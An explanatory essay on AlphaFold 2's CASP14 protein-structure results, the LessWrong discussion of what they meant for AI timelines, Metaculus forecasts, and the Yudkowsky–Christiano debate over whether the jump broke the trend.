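# AlphaFold 2 and the AI risk community: the debate over the CASP14 results of late 2020

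## What AlphaFold 2 achieved at CASP14

On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes held every two years, announced that the AI system AlphaFold 2 had largely solved that problem for single proteins. AlphaFold 2 was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), its predictions for about two thirds of the proteins were comparable in accuracy with laboratory experiments. People concerned about the risks of advanced AI took notice because a machine had outperformed the specialists on a scientific problem about fifty years old. At least one of them read this as a sign that human-level AI was closer, while others thought more about side effects, such as extra money and talent for AI research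 or easier design of biological weapons.

These comments come from a single thread with 22 replies, adamShimi's *[Linkpost] AlphaFold* (2020), which opened the same day on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a main topic. A thread that size cannot represent a whole community, and much of the fuller argument dates from 2021. LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, is for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The website Metaculus combines many people's forecasts into one community prediction.

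In this debate, "timelines" are estimates of when AI will match people across most intellectual work, so "shorter timelines" means an earlier date. Gradualism is the view that slightly weaker systems, with nearly as much impact, will precede powerful AI. Gradualists therefore expect few discontinuities, which are jumps that put progress many years ahead of the earlier trend. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised system because DeepMind built and trained it for one kind of task, whereas a general model handles many.

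### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, its structure, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, the protein's sequence, from DNA fairly easily, but finding the structure is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, long the main method, they grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, cites an estimate of about a year and $120,000 per protein. By late 2020, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists had recorded some 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

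In principle a computer could close that gap. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence alone should determine the structure. But Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take some 10^300 shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins nevertheless fold unaided, some within milliseconds. Simulating the physics works only for small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021).

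Researchers had also reported rapid progress in the early 1990s. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues suggest in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of those successes were "postdictions" of structures the predictors already knew. A group under the biologist John Moult started CASP in 1994 to rule that out. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public, and send teams only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to return up to five predictions for each protein. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made them.

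The fourteenth round, CASP14, took place in 2020. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), reports 97 research groups and 96 scoring units. Many of the units are domains, parts of a chain that fold more or less independently. The hardest class, "free modelling", contains targets with no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

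The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and look at one carbon atom in the backbone of each amino acid. They then work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide) and take the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a protein has 100 amino acids, of which 60 fall within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 95 within 4 and all 100 within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. The counts are cumulative, so an amino acid that is 3 ångströms out gets half credit, and small errors lower the score less than large ones.

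Lupas and colleagues, who were among the CASP14 assessors, give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 more and more of the details are right too. They put the level of experimental structures at 95. Moult's informal threshold is lower, at about 90, and the claim that two thirds of the predictions rivalled experiment is based on his threshold.

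### The scores

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, between those two thresholds. The table compares it with that of the first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered at CASP13 in 2018. The 2020 medians come from DeepMind, the 2018 medians from Bouatta and colleagues, and the leads from MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

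| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median GDT, all targets | 68.5 | 92.4 |
| Median GDT, hardest targets | 58.9 | 87.0 |
| Lead over next-best team, hardest targets | about 6 points | 25 points |

Few of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored far below the median. DeepMind's contest paper, Jumper, Evans and colleagues' *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021), reports that 58 of 92 domains scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70. According to the organisers' overview, another group did better than DeepMind on only four targets.

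CASP ranks teams by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average entry. CASP's *TS Analysis* lists z-scores, summed over all domains, of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 90.8 for the runner-up, the biochemist David Baker's group, among 146 entries. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next-best method, excluding the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein.

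These scores made the assessors suspicious. In August 2020, when they knew the entrant only as group 427, one of them remarked that it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. A membrane protein studied in Lupas's laboratory provided better evidence against a leak than anything in the ranking tables. The laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, so there was no answer to leak. AlphaFold 2's model of the protein scored around 80, and the next-best models scored around 55. Lupas told Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that, with the model as a guide, his laboratory had the structure in half an hour.

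The phrase "comparable with experiment" still needs to be read with some care. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023) compared predictions with electron density maps, the pictures of the atoms that X-ray experiments produce. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the structures that experimenters had deposited. Part of the gap came from distortion over long distances and from domains set at the wrong angle to one another. A contest that scores largely domain by domain will tend to miss errors in the angles between domains.

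### How the system works

The 2018 system predicted the distances between amino acids and left it to a separate procedure to build a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 goes from sequences to atomic coordinates in a single neural network. Jumper and colleagues describe the design in their method paper, and in outline it runs like this:

1. Search software looks through public databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up in a table, the sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If two positions tend to mutate together across species, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. The system can also take in a few measured structures of similar proteins, where any exist.
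2. The network sets up a second table, a map with one cell for every pair of amino acids. Its numbers describe how the two members of each pair relate to one another.
3. The two tables then revise each other through 48 successive blocks. Patterns in the alignment update the pair map, and the pair map in turn influences which parts of the alignment the network weights most heavily, a technique called attention that comes from language processing. The network also compares pairs in threes, because the distances between any three amino acids have to form a possible triangle.
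4. A further module produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and turns them into place before adding the side chains.
5. The results go back in at the start and the whole pass repeats. Along with the final structure the network gives a confidence estimate for each amino acid.

During training, an error in the final coordinates leads to corrections in every part of the network at once, whereas the older approach tuned the stages separately.

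To see how the network arrives at a structure, the team read out a provisional one after every block, which gave 192 for each protein over four passes. For one transporter protein, the right structure appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly its whole depth.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public data. Its announcement cites about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the shared archive of experimental results, and the method paper gives 30 April 2018 as the cut-off for their release dates. The team then had a trained network predict structures for some 356,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental ones. The main training run took about a week on 128 cores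 of Google's specialised chips, and fine-tuning took four more days. DeepMind called this amount of computing modest by the standards of large models at the time.

DeepMind entered CASP14 in the "human" category rather than the one for automatic servers, and its team did occasionally intervene. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) list the cases in *AlphaFold 2*, their slides for the CASP14 conference. In the most elaborate case, the team folded a chain of 2,180 amino acids in parts and then reassembled it. They later retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and it then reached similar accuracy on that chain without help.

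### What "solved" covered

The organisers worded their claim with some care. The press release quotes one of them, Andriy Kryshtafovych, as saying the problem "has been largely solved for single proteins", and a note adds that complexes of several proteins are "a next frontier". Moult told Scientific American that "in some sense the problem is solved". The 2021 overview described it as "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins".

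Complexes are the largest omission, since most proteins work together with others. CASP14 tested them in a separate category, where the organisers saw little overall progress since 2018. Three of the five targets on which AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 were parts of complexes. One was a piece of a bacterial flagellum made of 52 units, in which neighbouring chains swap segments. The organisers do not count that as a failure of computation, because no team had received information about the neighbouring chains. DeepMind later addressed complexes with AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3, as *Large language models facilitating modern molecular biology and novel drug development* describes.

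The evidence conflicts on how accurate AlphaFold 2 is for proteins with few known relatives. On the hardest CASP14 targets, the organisers found no loss of accuracy when alignments contained fewer sequences. Jumper and colleagues tested the model on thousands of newer structures and found that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. The larger sample is probably the better guide. ORF8 shows how both findings can be true. Its prediction scored 87 from only 24 sequences, but the team had to find five of those by hand and run extra versions of the model.

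AlphaFold 2 also predicts fixed shapes, but many proteins move. One CASP14 target was a transporter that can open towards either side of the cell membrane. The system's first five predictions were nearly identical, and the team obtained the other form only by cutting the alignment down to 30 sequences and supplying selected structures as templates. Some proteins, or stretches of them, have no settled shape. The organisers saw signs that AlphaFold 2 sometimes varied its predictions in such regions, but had little experimental data to check those predictions against. Bouatta and colleagues suggest thinking of AlphaFold 2 as predicting the structure a protein takes under the conditions in which it is likely to crystallise.

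AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the physical process by which the chain folds into it. Some scientists objected to the word "solution" for this reason, and also because AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, which a folding protein has no access to. The organisers answered that it is a mistake to demand a special folding route. A protein's free energy falls steadily as it folds, which is enough to guide it, and biologists have designed many working proteins without planning a route. Lupas and colleagues regard part of the dispute as semantics, though they also conclude that AlphaFold 2 was not the last step.

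AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, separates the problems that people lump together as "protein folding". He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem of predicting a single chain's structure from a list of related sequences, setting aside special cases such as proteins that need a metal atom to hold their shape. He expected most of the rest, including complexes, to be engineering work, possibly very laborious but with a known path to a solution. The exception was the folding process, which he thought might take five, ten or a hundred years to solve.

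## Did the result mean general AI was closer?

adamShimi opened the LessWrong thread with a short opinion and an invitation to disagree. He thought AlphaFold 2 was a useful application of AI that "doesn't really improve capabilities", and so good news even for someone whose main concern is safety. Most of the replies were about biology. Only five dealt with AI risk or timelines, and he wrote two of those himself. The one comment that mentioned timelines has four points in the site's voting, against 41 for a comment about proteins with no known relatives.

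### What the commenters disagreed about

A user called dxu did not expect AlphaFold 2 to have much direct effect on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), but counted it as "another update in favor of shorter timelines", like AlphaGo and AlphaZero. An "update" is a change in one's probabilities in response to evidence. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero was a successor that learned several board games by playing against itself.

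James Miller suggested that the result might bring general superintelligence sooner by greatly increasing AI funding and drawing talent into the field. DirectedEvolution doubted that many technical advances are purely good where existential risk is concerned, since progress in bioengineering might make biological weapons easier to create and progress in AI creates demand for more AI. John Wentworth, whose comment was mostly a sceptical forecast about biology, added that the result was interesting "from the AI angle".

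adamShimi gave some ground. He accepted that attracting more people to AI was probably a real problem, but said that any AI advance does that, and that if advances are unavoidable he would rather see ones like this. He also drew a comparison that looks better now than it may have done then. AlphaFold 2, he wrote, did not directly increase the risk from AI in the way that GPT-3 did. GPT-3 was the large language model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2020.

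These people were partly answering different questions. Miller and adamShimi were discussing what AlphaFold 2 would cause, while dxu was discussing what it was evidence of. Both adamShimi and dxu could have been right, because a protein model could contribute nothing to general AI and still be evidence that general AI was nearer than people had thought.

Miller's argument is the hardest to check. Some AI advances attract far more money than others, and AlphaFold 2, which made headlines around the world, may have been one of them. But language models became the main draw for investors within a couple of years, so it would be very difficult to work out how much of the later investment would have come without AlphaFold 2.

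### How much should one specialised success count?

The case for a small update starts with the favourable conditions. DeepMind had about 170,000 measured structures to train on, a numerical measure of the network's error, and a contest that tested the result fairly. The team also built knowledge of protein geometry into the network. Much intellectual work lacks these advantages. A scientist deciding which question to study next, for example, has no archive of 170,000 correct decisions to learn from. And the trained network could only predict protein structures.

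dxu did not spell out the case on the other side, but the comparison with AlphaGo suggests how it might go. Go is an artificial world with exact rules, in which a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford. Proteins come from nature, and specialists had worked on the problem for decades. Anyone who had dismissed AlphaGo because it only played a game could not dismiss AlphaFold 2 on the same grounds. The network's debt to language processing also suggests that the same methods work on very different kinds of problem. None of this removes the objection about data and scoring, since Go has a clear score too.

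Bayes' rule gives a way to see what is at stake. It works with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if timelines are short ÷ chance of the evidence if they are long)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone in 2020 gave general AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose they also thought a result like AlphaFold 2 had a 30 per cent chance of appearing by 2020 if general AI was going to arrive by that date, and a 20 per cent chance if it was not. The result would then be 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so seeing it would raise their odds to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27 per cent.

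With a ratio of 1.1 the probability rises only to about 22 per cent, and with a ratio of 3 it rises to 43 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, this person would have to think AlphaFold 2 was four times as likely if timelines were short as if they were long. A ratio that high seems hard to justify for a system that does one task.

Updating on both AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 also risks counting the same evidence twice. If each got a ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the 20 per cent to 36 per cent. That is correct only if AlphaFold 2 was still news to someone who had already taken AlphaGo into account. Someone who had concluded in 2016 that DeepMind could win at tasks with a clear score, and who then saw the first AlphaFold lead the field in 2018, should have been less surprised in 2020 and updated less. The similarity that dxu noted with the phrase "in a similar vein" is therefore also a reason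 to update less. A small update towards shorter timelines seems reasonable, but a large one would need an argument that nobody in the thread made.

### What the Metaculus forecasts show

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question that opened in January 2020, so it has a record of forecasts from both before and after CASP14. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists what counts as "weakly general". *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives four tests:

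- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation;
- score at least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- do well on the Winograd challenge, a set of language comprehension problems;
- play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge.

One unified system has to do all four without excessive training data. The post points out that this is easier than fully matching human intelligence.

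Every date in this table is a forecast for the less demanding of Metaculus's two questions about general AI, which are easy to confuse. The harder one also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| When people made the forecast | Expected date of the first weakly general AI |
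|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| November 2020 | 2032 |
| February 2021 | 2036 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022 | 2042, then 2036 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| December 2024 | October 2026 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |

The big early drop in the expected date, from 2050 to 2032, came before the CASP14 announcement. In the ten weeks after the announcement, the date moved later by four years, the opposite of what dxu's reading would suggest. This may not mean much, because four years was small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2021, the middle half of the community's probability ran from 2029 to 2059.

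The crowd also changed, and newcomers with different opinions can move a community forecast even if nobody changes their mind. The Decoder reports about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by the time of its article, which followed the release of GPT-4. In one month in spring 2022, the number rose from 284 to 354.

Nobody has a settled explanation for the drift to 2047 during 2021. Forecasters may have expected a successor to GPT-3 that did not appear. The fall that followed is also hard to attribute to a single event. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* discussed a plot of the harder question, which has a similar shape. One put the turning point at about December 2021 but could not think of anything important enough that month, since PaLM, Gato and other well-known models came out later. Another suggested chain-of-thought prompting, which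 gets language models to write out their reasoning in steps, but thought the data too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. The Decoder attributes the fall to recent advances in AI, "especially in language models".

A single event can move a forecast when it bears directly on the question. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, the community's estimate of the chance that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30 to 90 per cent after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of middling strength. AlphaFold 2 had no such direct bearing on any of the four tests for weakly general AI.

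The Metaculus question was still open in June 2026, with about 1,700 forecasters and a range from November 2026 to March 2032 around the central date. That date was 20 months later than it had been in December 2024, although AI had improved quickly since then. The criteria are probably part of the reason, because even an extremely capable model can leave the question open until someone shows that it passes all four tests, including the video game, under the stated conditions.

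### General and specialised systems since 2025

Mathematics offers the clearest case of general models doing new science. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By December 2026, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked such models for failing to multiply reliably. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

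The breadth of OpenAI's mathematics results matters as much as their difficulty. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a release of work on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The release includes full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent, and 42 per cent come with a complete, computer-checked proof. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. DeepMind, by contrast, had needed a network designed around the geometry of proteins to solve one problem.

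Proteins make a better test of the 2020 argument because general models compete there with AlphaFold 2's descendants and rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. A laboratory partner, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 showed evidence of binding. Of those 35, 18 were for one target and only one was for another.

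Specialised models still did part of the work. In the first of these design campaigns, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two other specialised models filtered the candidates before anyone made them. The general model did much better than specialised ones on some other tasks. For example, it scored 93 per cent on predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, while the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50 per cent. OpenAI notes that memorised structures may have raised some of the benchmark scores.

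Six years after CASP14, the general models were still far behind a specialised one at the task that made AlphaFold 2 famous. When predicting a whole structure from the sequence alone, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on the TM-score, which measures how well two shapes match, with 1 being perfect. ESMFold2, a specialised model developed by Biohub, averaged 0.93. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 also surpasses AlphaFold 3, and describes a crowded field of specialised protein models that are improving quickly.

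At least one result supports the other side. TecStudio's *Anthropic lança Mythos 5.2, versão avançada do Fable que supera AlphaFold2* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a general model from Anthropic, beat AlphaFold 2 at modelling viral capsids, the protein shells of viruses. Capsids are complexes of many protein chains, and AlphaFold 2 was weak on complexes from the beginning. A system from 2020 is also easier to beat than the specialised models of 2026.

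The line between specialized systems like AlphaFold 2 and general language models has also become harder to draw. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict it, but not when Tu shuffled the protein. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model Tu ran, while OpenAI's models showed no sign of the ability. The Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after their training data ended, so they had not simply memorized the answers. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained them on protein sequences in bulk. If so, part of their skill comes from a large public collection of biological data, as AlphaFold 2's does, and is weaker evidence of general reasoning than it first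 appears.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes another way of combining general and specialised models. A general-purpose research model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average. Anthropic had earlier shown Claude designing proteins by running such models itself. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports that those designs included working binders for 14 of 15 targets. He argues that Claude had not learned the physics of proteins, and that the novelty was letting people who are not protein designers direct the specialised tools in plain language.

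In 2020, adamShimi correctly commented that a protein model did not itself make AI more general, but a general model that can operate specialised ones can do more than it could alone. DirectedEvolution's worry that year about biological weapons becomes more serious if using these tools takes less expertise, although a protein that binds its target is far from being a weapon.

General AI advanced very quickly after 2020, so dxu's update was in the right direction. Whether the reason was right depends on what dxu meant by the comparison with AlphaGo, and the one-sentence comment fits two readings. dxu may have meant that systems like AlphaFold 2 would grow into general ones. Later progress counts against this, because it came mainly from language models. adamShimi had named GPT-3 as the more worrying development on the day of the announcement. Or dxu may have meant that neural networks would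 go on to solve hard problems wherever there is a reliable way to check the answer. That idea has held up much better, and the best example is computer-checked proofs in mathematics.

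## Was it a break from the trend?

AlphaFold 2 also became evidence in an older argument about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or in a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of that argument, explains why people who worry about AI risk care about the answer. If progress is gradual, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to react. Researchers would have to finish the safety work before a jump, without a similar system to try it on.

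The argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had. Yudkowsky thought the step from human-like AI to vastly superhuman AI, often called "takeoff", would take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the leading gradualist. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

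### The exchange of September 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's essay section by section in a chat channel, then argued with Christiano until past midnight. The transcript, Yudkowsky (2021), came out that November. AlphaFold 2 comes up only a few times, usually in a list with AlphaGo and GPT-3.

In his essay, Christiano had asked for historical examples of sudden breakthroughs. Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and AlphaFold 2. He said AlphaFold 2 had shocked everyone in protein folding, even after the shock of the first AlphaFold. In his view, its parts had precedents scattered around AI research, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He argued that if progress were smooth, somebody else should have had a system "90% as good" before DeepMind built its own, an expectation he attributed to Hanson,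 who took no part in the conversation. He said people convinced by Hanson's arguments or Christiano's essay were the sort who get "caught flatfooted" by such results.

The contest scores support the narrow claim that AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of its rivals. On the hardest targets, the next-best team scored roughly 62 to AlphaFold 2's 87, which is about 70 per cent as good if one takes the score at face value. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes targets on which the next-best method scored around 20, no better than random, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. The first AlphaFold was much less dominant in 2018, when it made the best prediction for only a third of the targets.

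A gradualist can still point to the first AlphaFold as the slightly weaker system that came before. Yudkowsky's answer was that there is always some precursor, but one with 95 per cent of the technology need not have 95 per cent of the effect, or even 10 per cent. Only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding structures. He compared this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 further splits on average, but grows without limit if each sets off 1.001.

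The history of protein prediction has a better example than the one he gave. AlQuraishi had built a network that, like AlphaFold 2, went all the way from sequence data to a finished shape. He entered it at CASP13 and reported in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that it did "not very well", partly because of technical problems and partly because it made little use of the sequence alignments that other teams relied on. So an important part of AlphaFold 2's design was public two years earlier and had almost no effect on the rankings.

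When Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 already counted as a strange prototype that jumps to a huge impact, Christiano's reply was mostly about its value. He said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, but guessed that its value was "pretty small". He would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost, but even a tenfold return would not surprise him if someone had picked the case because it worked well. Selection is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's list, since nobody brings up the DeepMind projects that went nowhere.

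He also expected jumps in areas where people had not yet invested much. In Go, he said, the jump came when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and it was worth only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI by the time it was close to transforming the economy, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

It is hard to say whether protein prediction was a neglected field in this sense. Nearly a hundred groups entered CASP14, so the field was not short of people. But most were academic, and AlQuraishi thought in 2018 that DeepMind had found its simple ideas only because it had the staff and computers to try many others quickly. He credited about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to those ideas and half to engineering. He also warned against expecting a repeat, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time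 only once". The arrival of a rich newcomer explains the 2018 result well, but it is a weaker explanation for the same team's larger gain two years later, unless DeepMind was still increasing its effort.

A commenter in a later Alignment Forum thread turned this difficulty into a general objection, arguing that whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a gradualist could therefore say that few people had been working on that particular part of the field.

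Christiano answered that his claim was about how often such surprises happen. He argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it by many routes, so most progress is gradual on most measures. He thought abrupt successes by overlooked approaches made up a small share of technological progress. A new technology usually starts worse than the old one, and in a big field people notice it and invest before it pulls ahead. He made an exception for large private projects whose owners say nothing in public for a while, since outsiders miss the steady improvement and see only a jump.

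That exception fits AlphaFold 2 closely. DeepMind worked on it in private, and outsiders had one measurement in 2018 and the next in 2020, so steady progress inside the company would have looked to them like a sudden leap. The result could still fit the view that technology develops gradually, but it offers little reassurance that gradual progress would give the public a warning.

Another commenter in the thread suggested that jumps in narrow fields average out across a wider field. The objector accepted this but replied that a few advances matter far more than the rest. The Manhattan Project might look like a small step in military technology as a whole, even though it produced the atomic bomb.

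Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky could not claim credit each time a sudden leap occurred, because Yudkowsky said his view permitted such leaps but did not require any particular one. Christiano told him he had "to be able to say something in advance". In comments under the published transcript, Christiano called the "flatfooted" remark frustrating and condescending, and offered to bet on almost anything. He suggested that if Yudkowsky gave surprising events a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gave them 5 per cent, they could collect a batch of such forecasts and see who did better.

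Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano settled on 8 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in mid-2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability, the result favours his view by a factor of two or more, which is useful evidence but comes from only one question. Neither man had recorded a comparable forecast for AlphaFold 2 in the exchange, so they can't be scored on it in the same way.

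### How many years ahead was it?

AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases of sudden technological progress, measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

years ahead = (actual score − score the trend predicted) ÷ earlier gain per year

The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that no system had scored much above 40 before 2018. For the hardest targets, the top scores were roughly 40 in 2016, 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The earlier trend is hard to define because the pace of progress had varied. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* describes a curve that was nearly flat for about ten years before 2012, then rose as teams learned to extract clues from sequence alignments and later to apply deep learning to them. AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold gained about 1.8 times as much as the average contest between 2012 and 2016. If its gain was the 19 points between 2016 and 2018,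 the earlier average was between 10 and 11 points per contest, or about 5.3 a year.

The table starts from the 2018 score in every row and changes only the assumed speed.

| Speed taken as the trend | Points per year | Predicted score for 2020 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | 78 | 0.9 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 5.3 | 70 | 3.3 |
| The slow decade before 2012 | 1 | 61 | 26 |

The same result is therefore either 0.9 years early or 26 years early. The 26 is especially sensitive to the assumed rate of progress, because one point a year is only a stand-in for "basically flat". At half a point a year the answer would be 54 years, and with no progress at all the formula would divide by zero. The top row is sensitive too, since using 58 instead of 59 for 2018 raises it from 0.9 years to 1.2.

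The middle row makes a better baseline than either extreme. By 2018 people in the field knew that the slow decade was over and broadly why, so they would not have extrapolated from it. The speed between 2016 and 2018 includes DeepMind's first jump, so using it would mean treating one surprise as normal when judging the next.

Another approach is to leave DeepMind out of the trend. Starting from a score of 40 in 2016 and adding 5.3 points a year gives 61 for 2020, almost exactly the next-best team's score. By this calculation, the rest of the field was still following its earlier trend and DeepMind was about five years ahead. The match may be partly luck, since the figures are rough and come from different sources. The other teams might also have scored lower without DeepMind, which had explained its 2018 method in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it.

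All of these calculations give a point the same weight anywhere on the scale, which is doubtful for a score that cannot go above 100, because improvement normally gets harder near the top. One can allow for this by measuring the best system's distance from a perfect score, which was 60 points in 2016, 41 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. The distance shrank by about a third from 2016 to 2018 and by about two thirds from 2018 to 2020. At the earlier rate, it would have been 28 points in 2020 and would have reached 13 in about 2024. Even against the fastest baseline, then, AlphaFold 2 looks about four years early, not less than one, once the ceiling is taken into account.

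A forecaster pointed out in a late 2021 essay on Metaculus that the ceiling also rules out another improvement of this size unless the organisers change the task or how they measure it. Any later chart of the score will show a steep rise followed by a plateau, whatever happens to the underlying science.

Variation in target difficulty between contests is a smaller problem. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that it makes comparisons between years unreliable, and in 2020 he worried that that year's targets might have been easy. The organisers checked and found them harder than in the previous few contests, so the scores probably understate the improvement.

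It seems most reasonable to estimate that AlphaFold 2 was three to five years ahead of the trend. That is a real break, though a modest one compared with the sudden transformation Yudkowsky expects from more advanced AI. Christiano accepted a similar jump, of a few years, for Go.

It does not settle their disagreement about effects, because a steady rise in a score can carry a system past the point where people start to use it. The user gwern made a similar point about GPT-3 in the comments under Yudkowsky's transcript. He argued that a straight line on a language benchmark is little help if nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. Protein prediction was easier in that respect. AlQuraishi had already said that one could call the problem solved in outline at an average score of about 85, though people did not know when a system would reach it.

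### What forecasters expected

In 2018, AlQuraishi forecast that the field might reach an average score of 85 in two more contests, by 2022, if the trend, including the first AlphaFold, continued. He added that there was no real reason to believe it would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. On a stricter version of the score, which gives more weight to fine detail, the field was much further from a solution.

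The advance took one contest. When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not". He had expected a median between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. Even after hearing DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. A few days later, he learned it was 92.4. He had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

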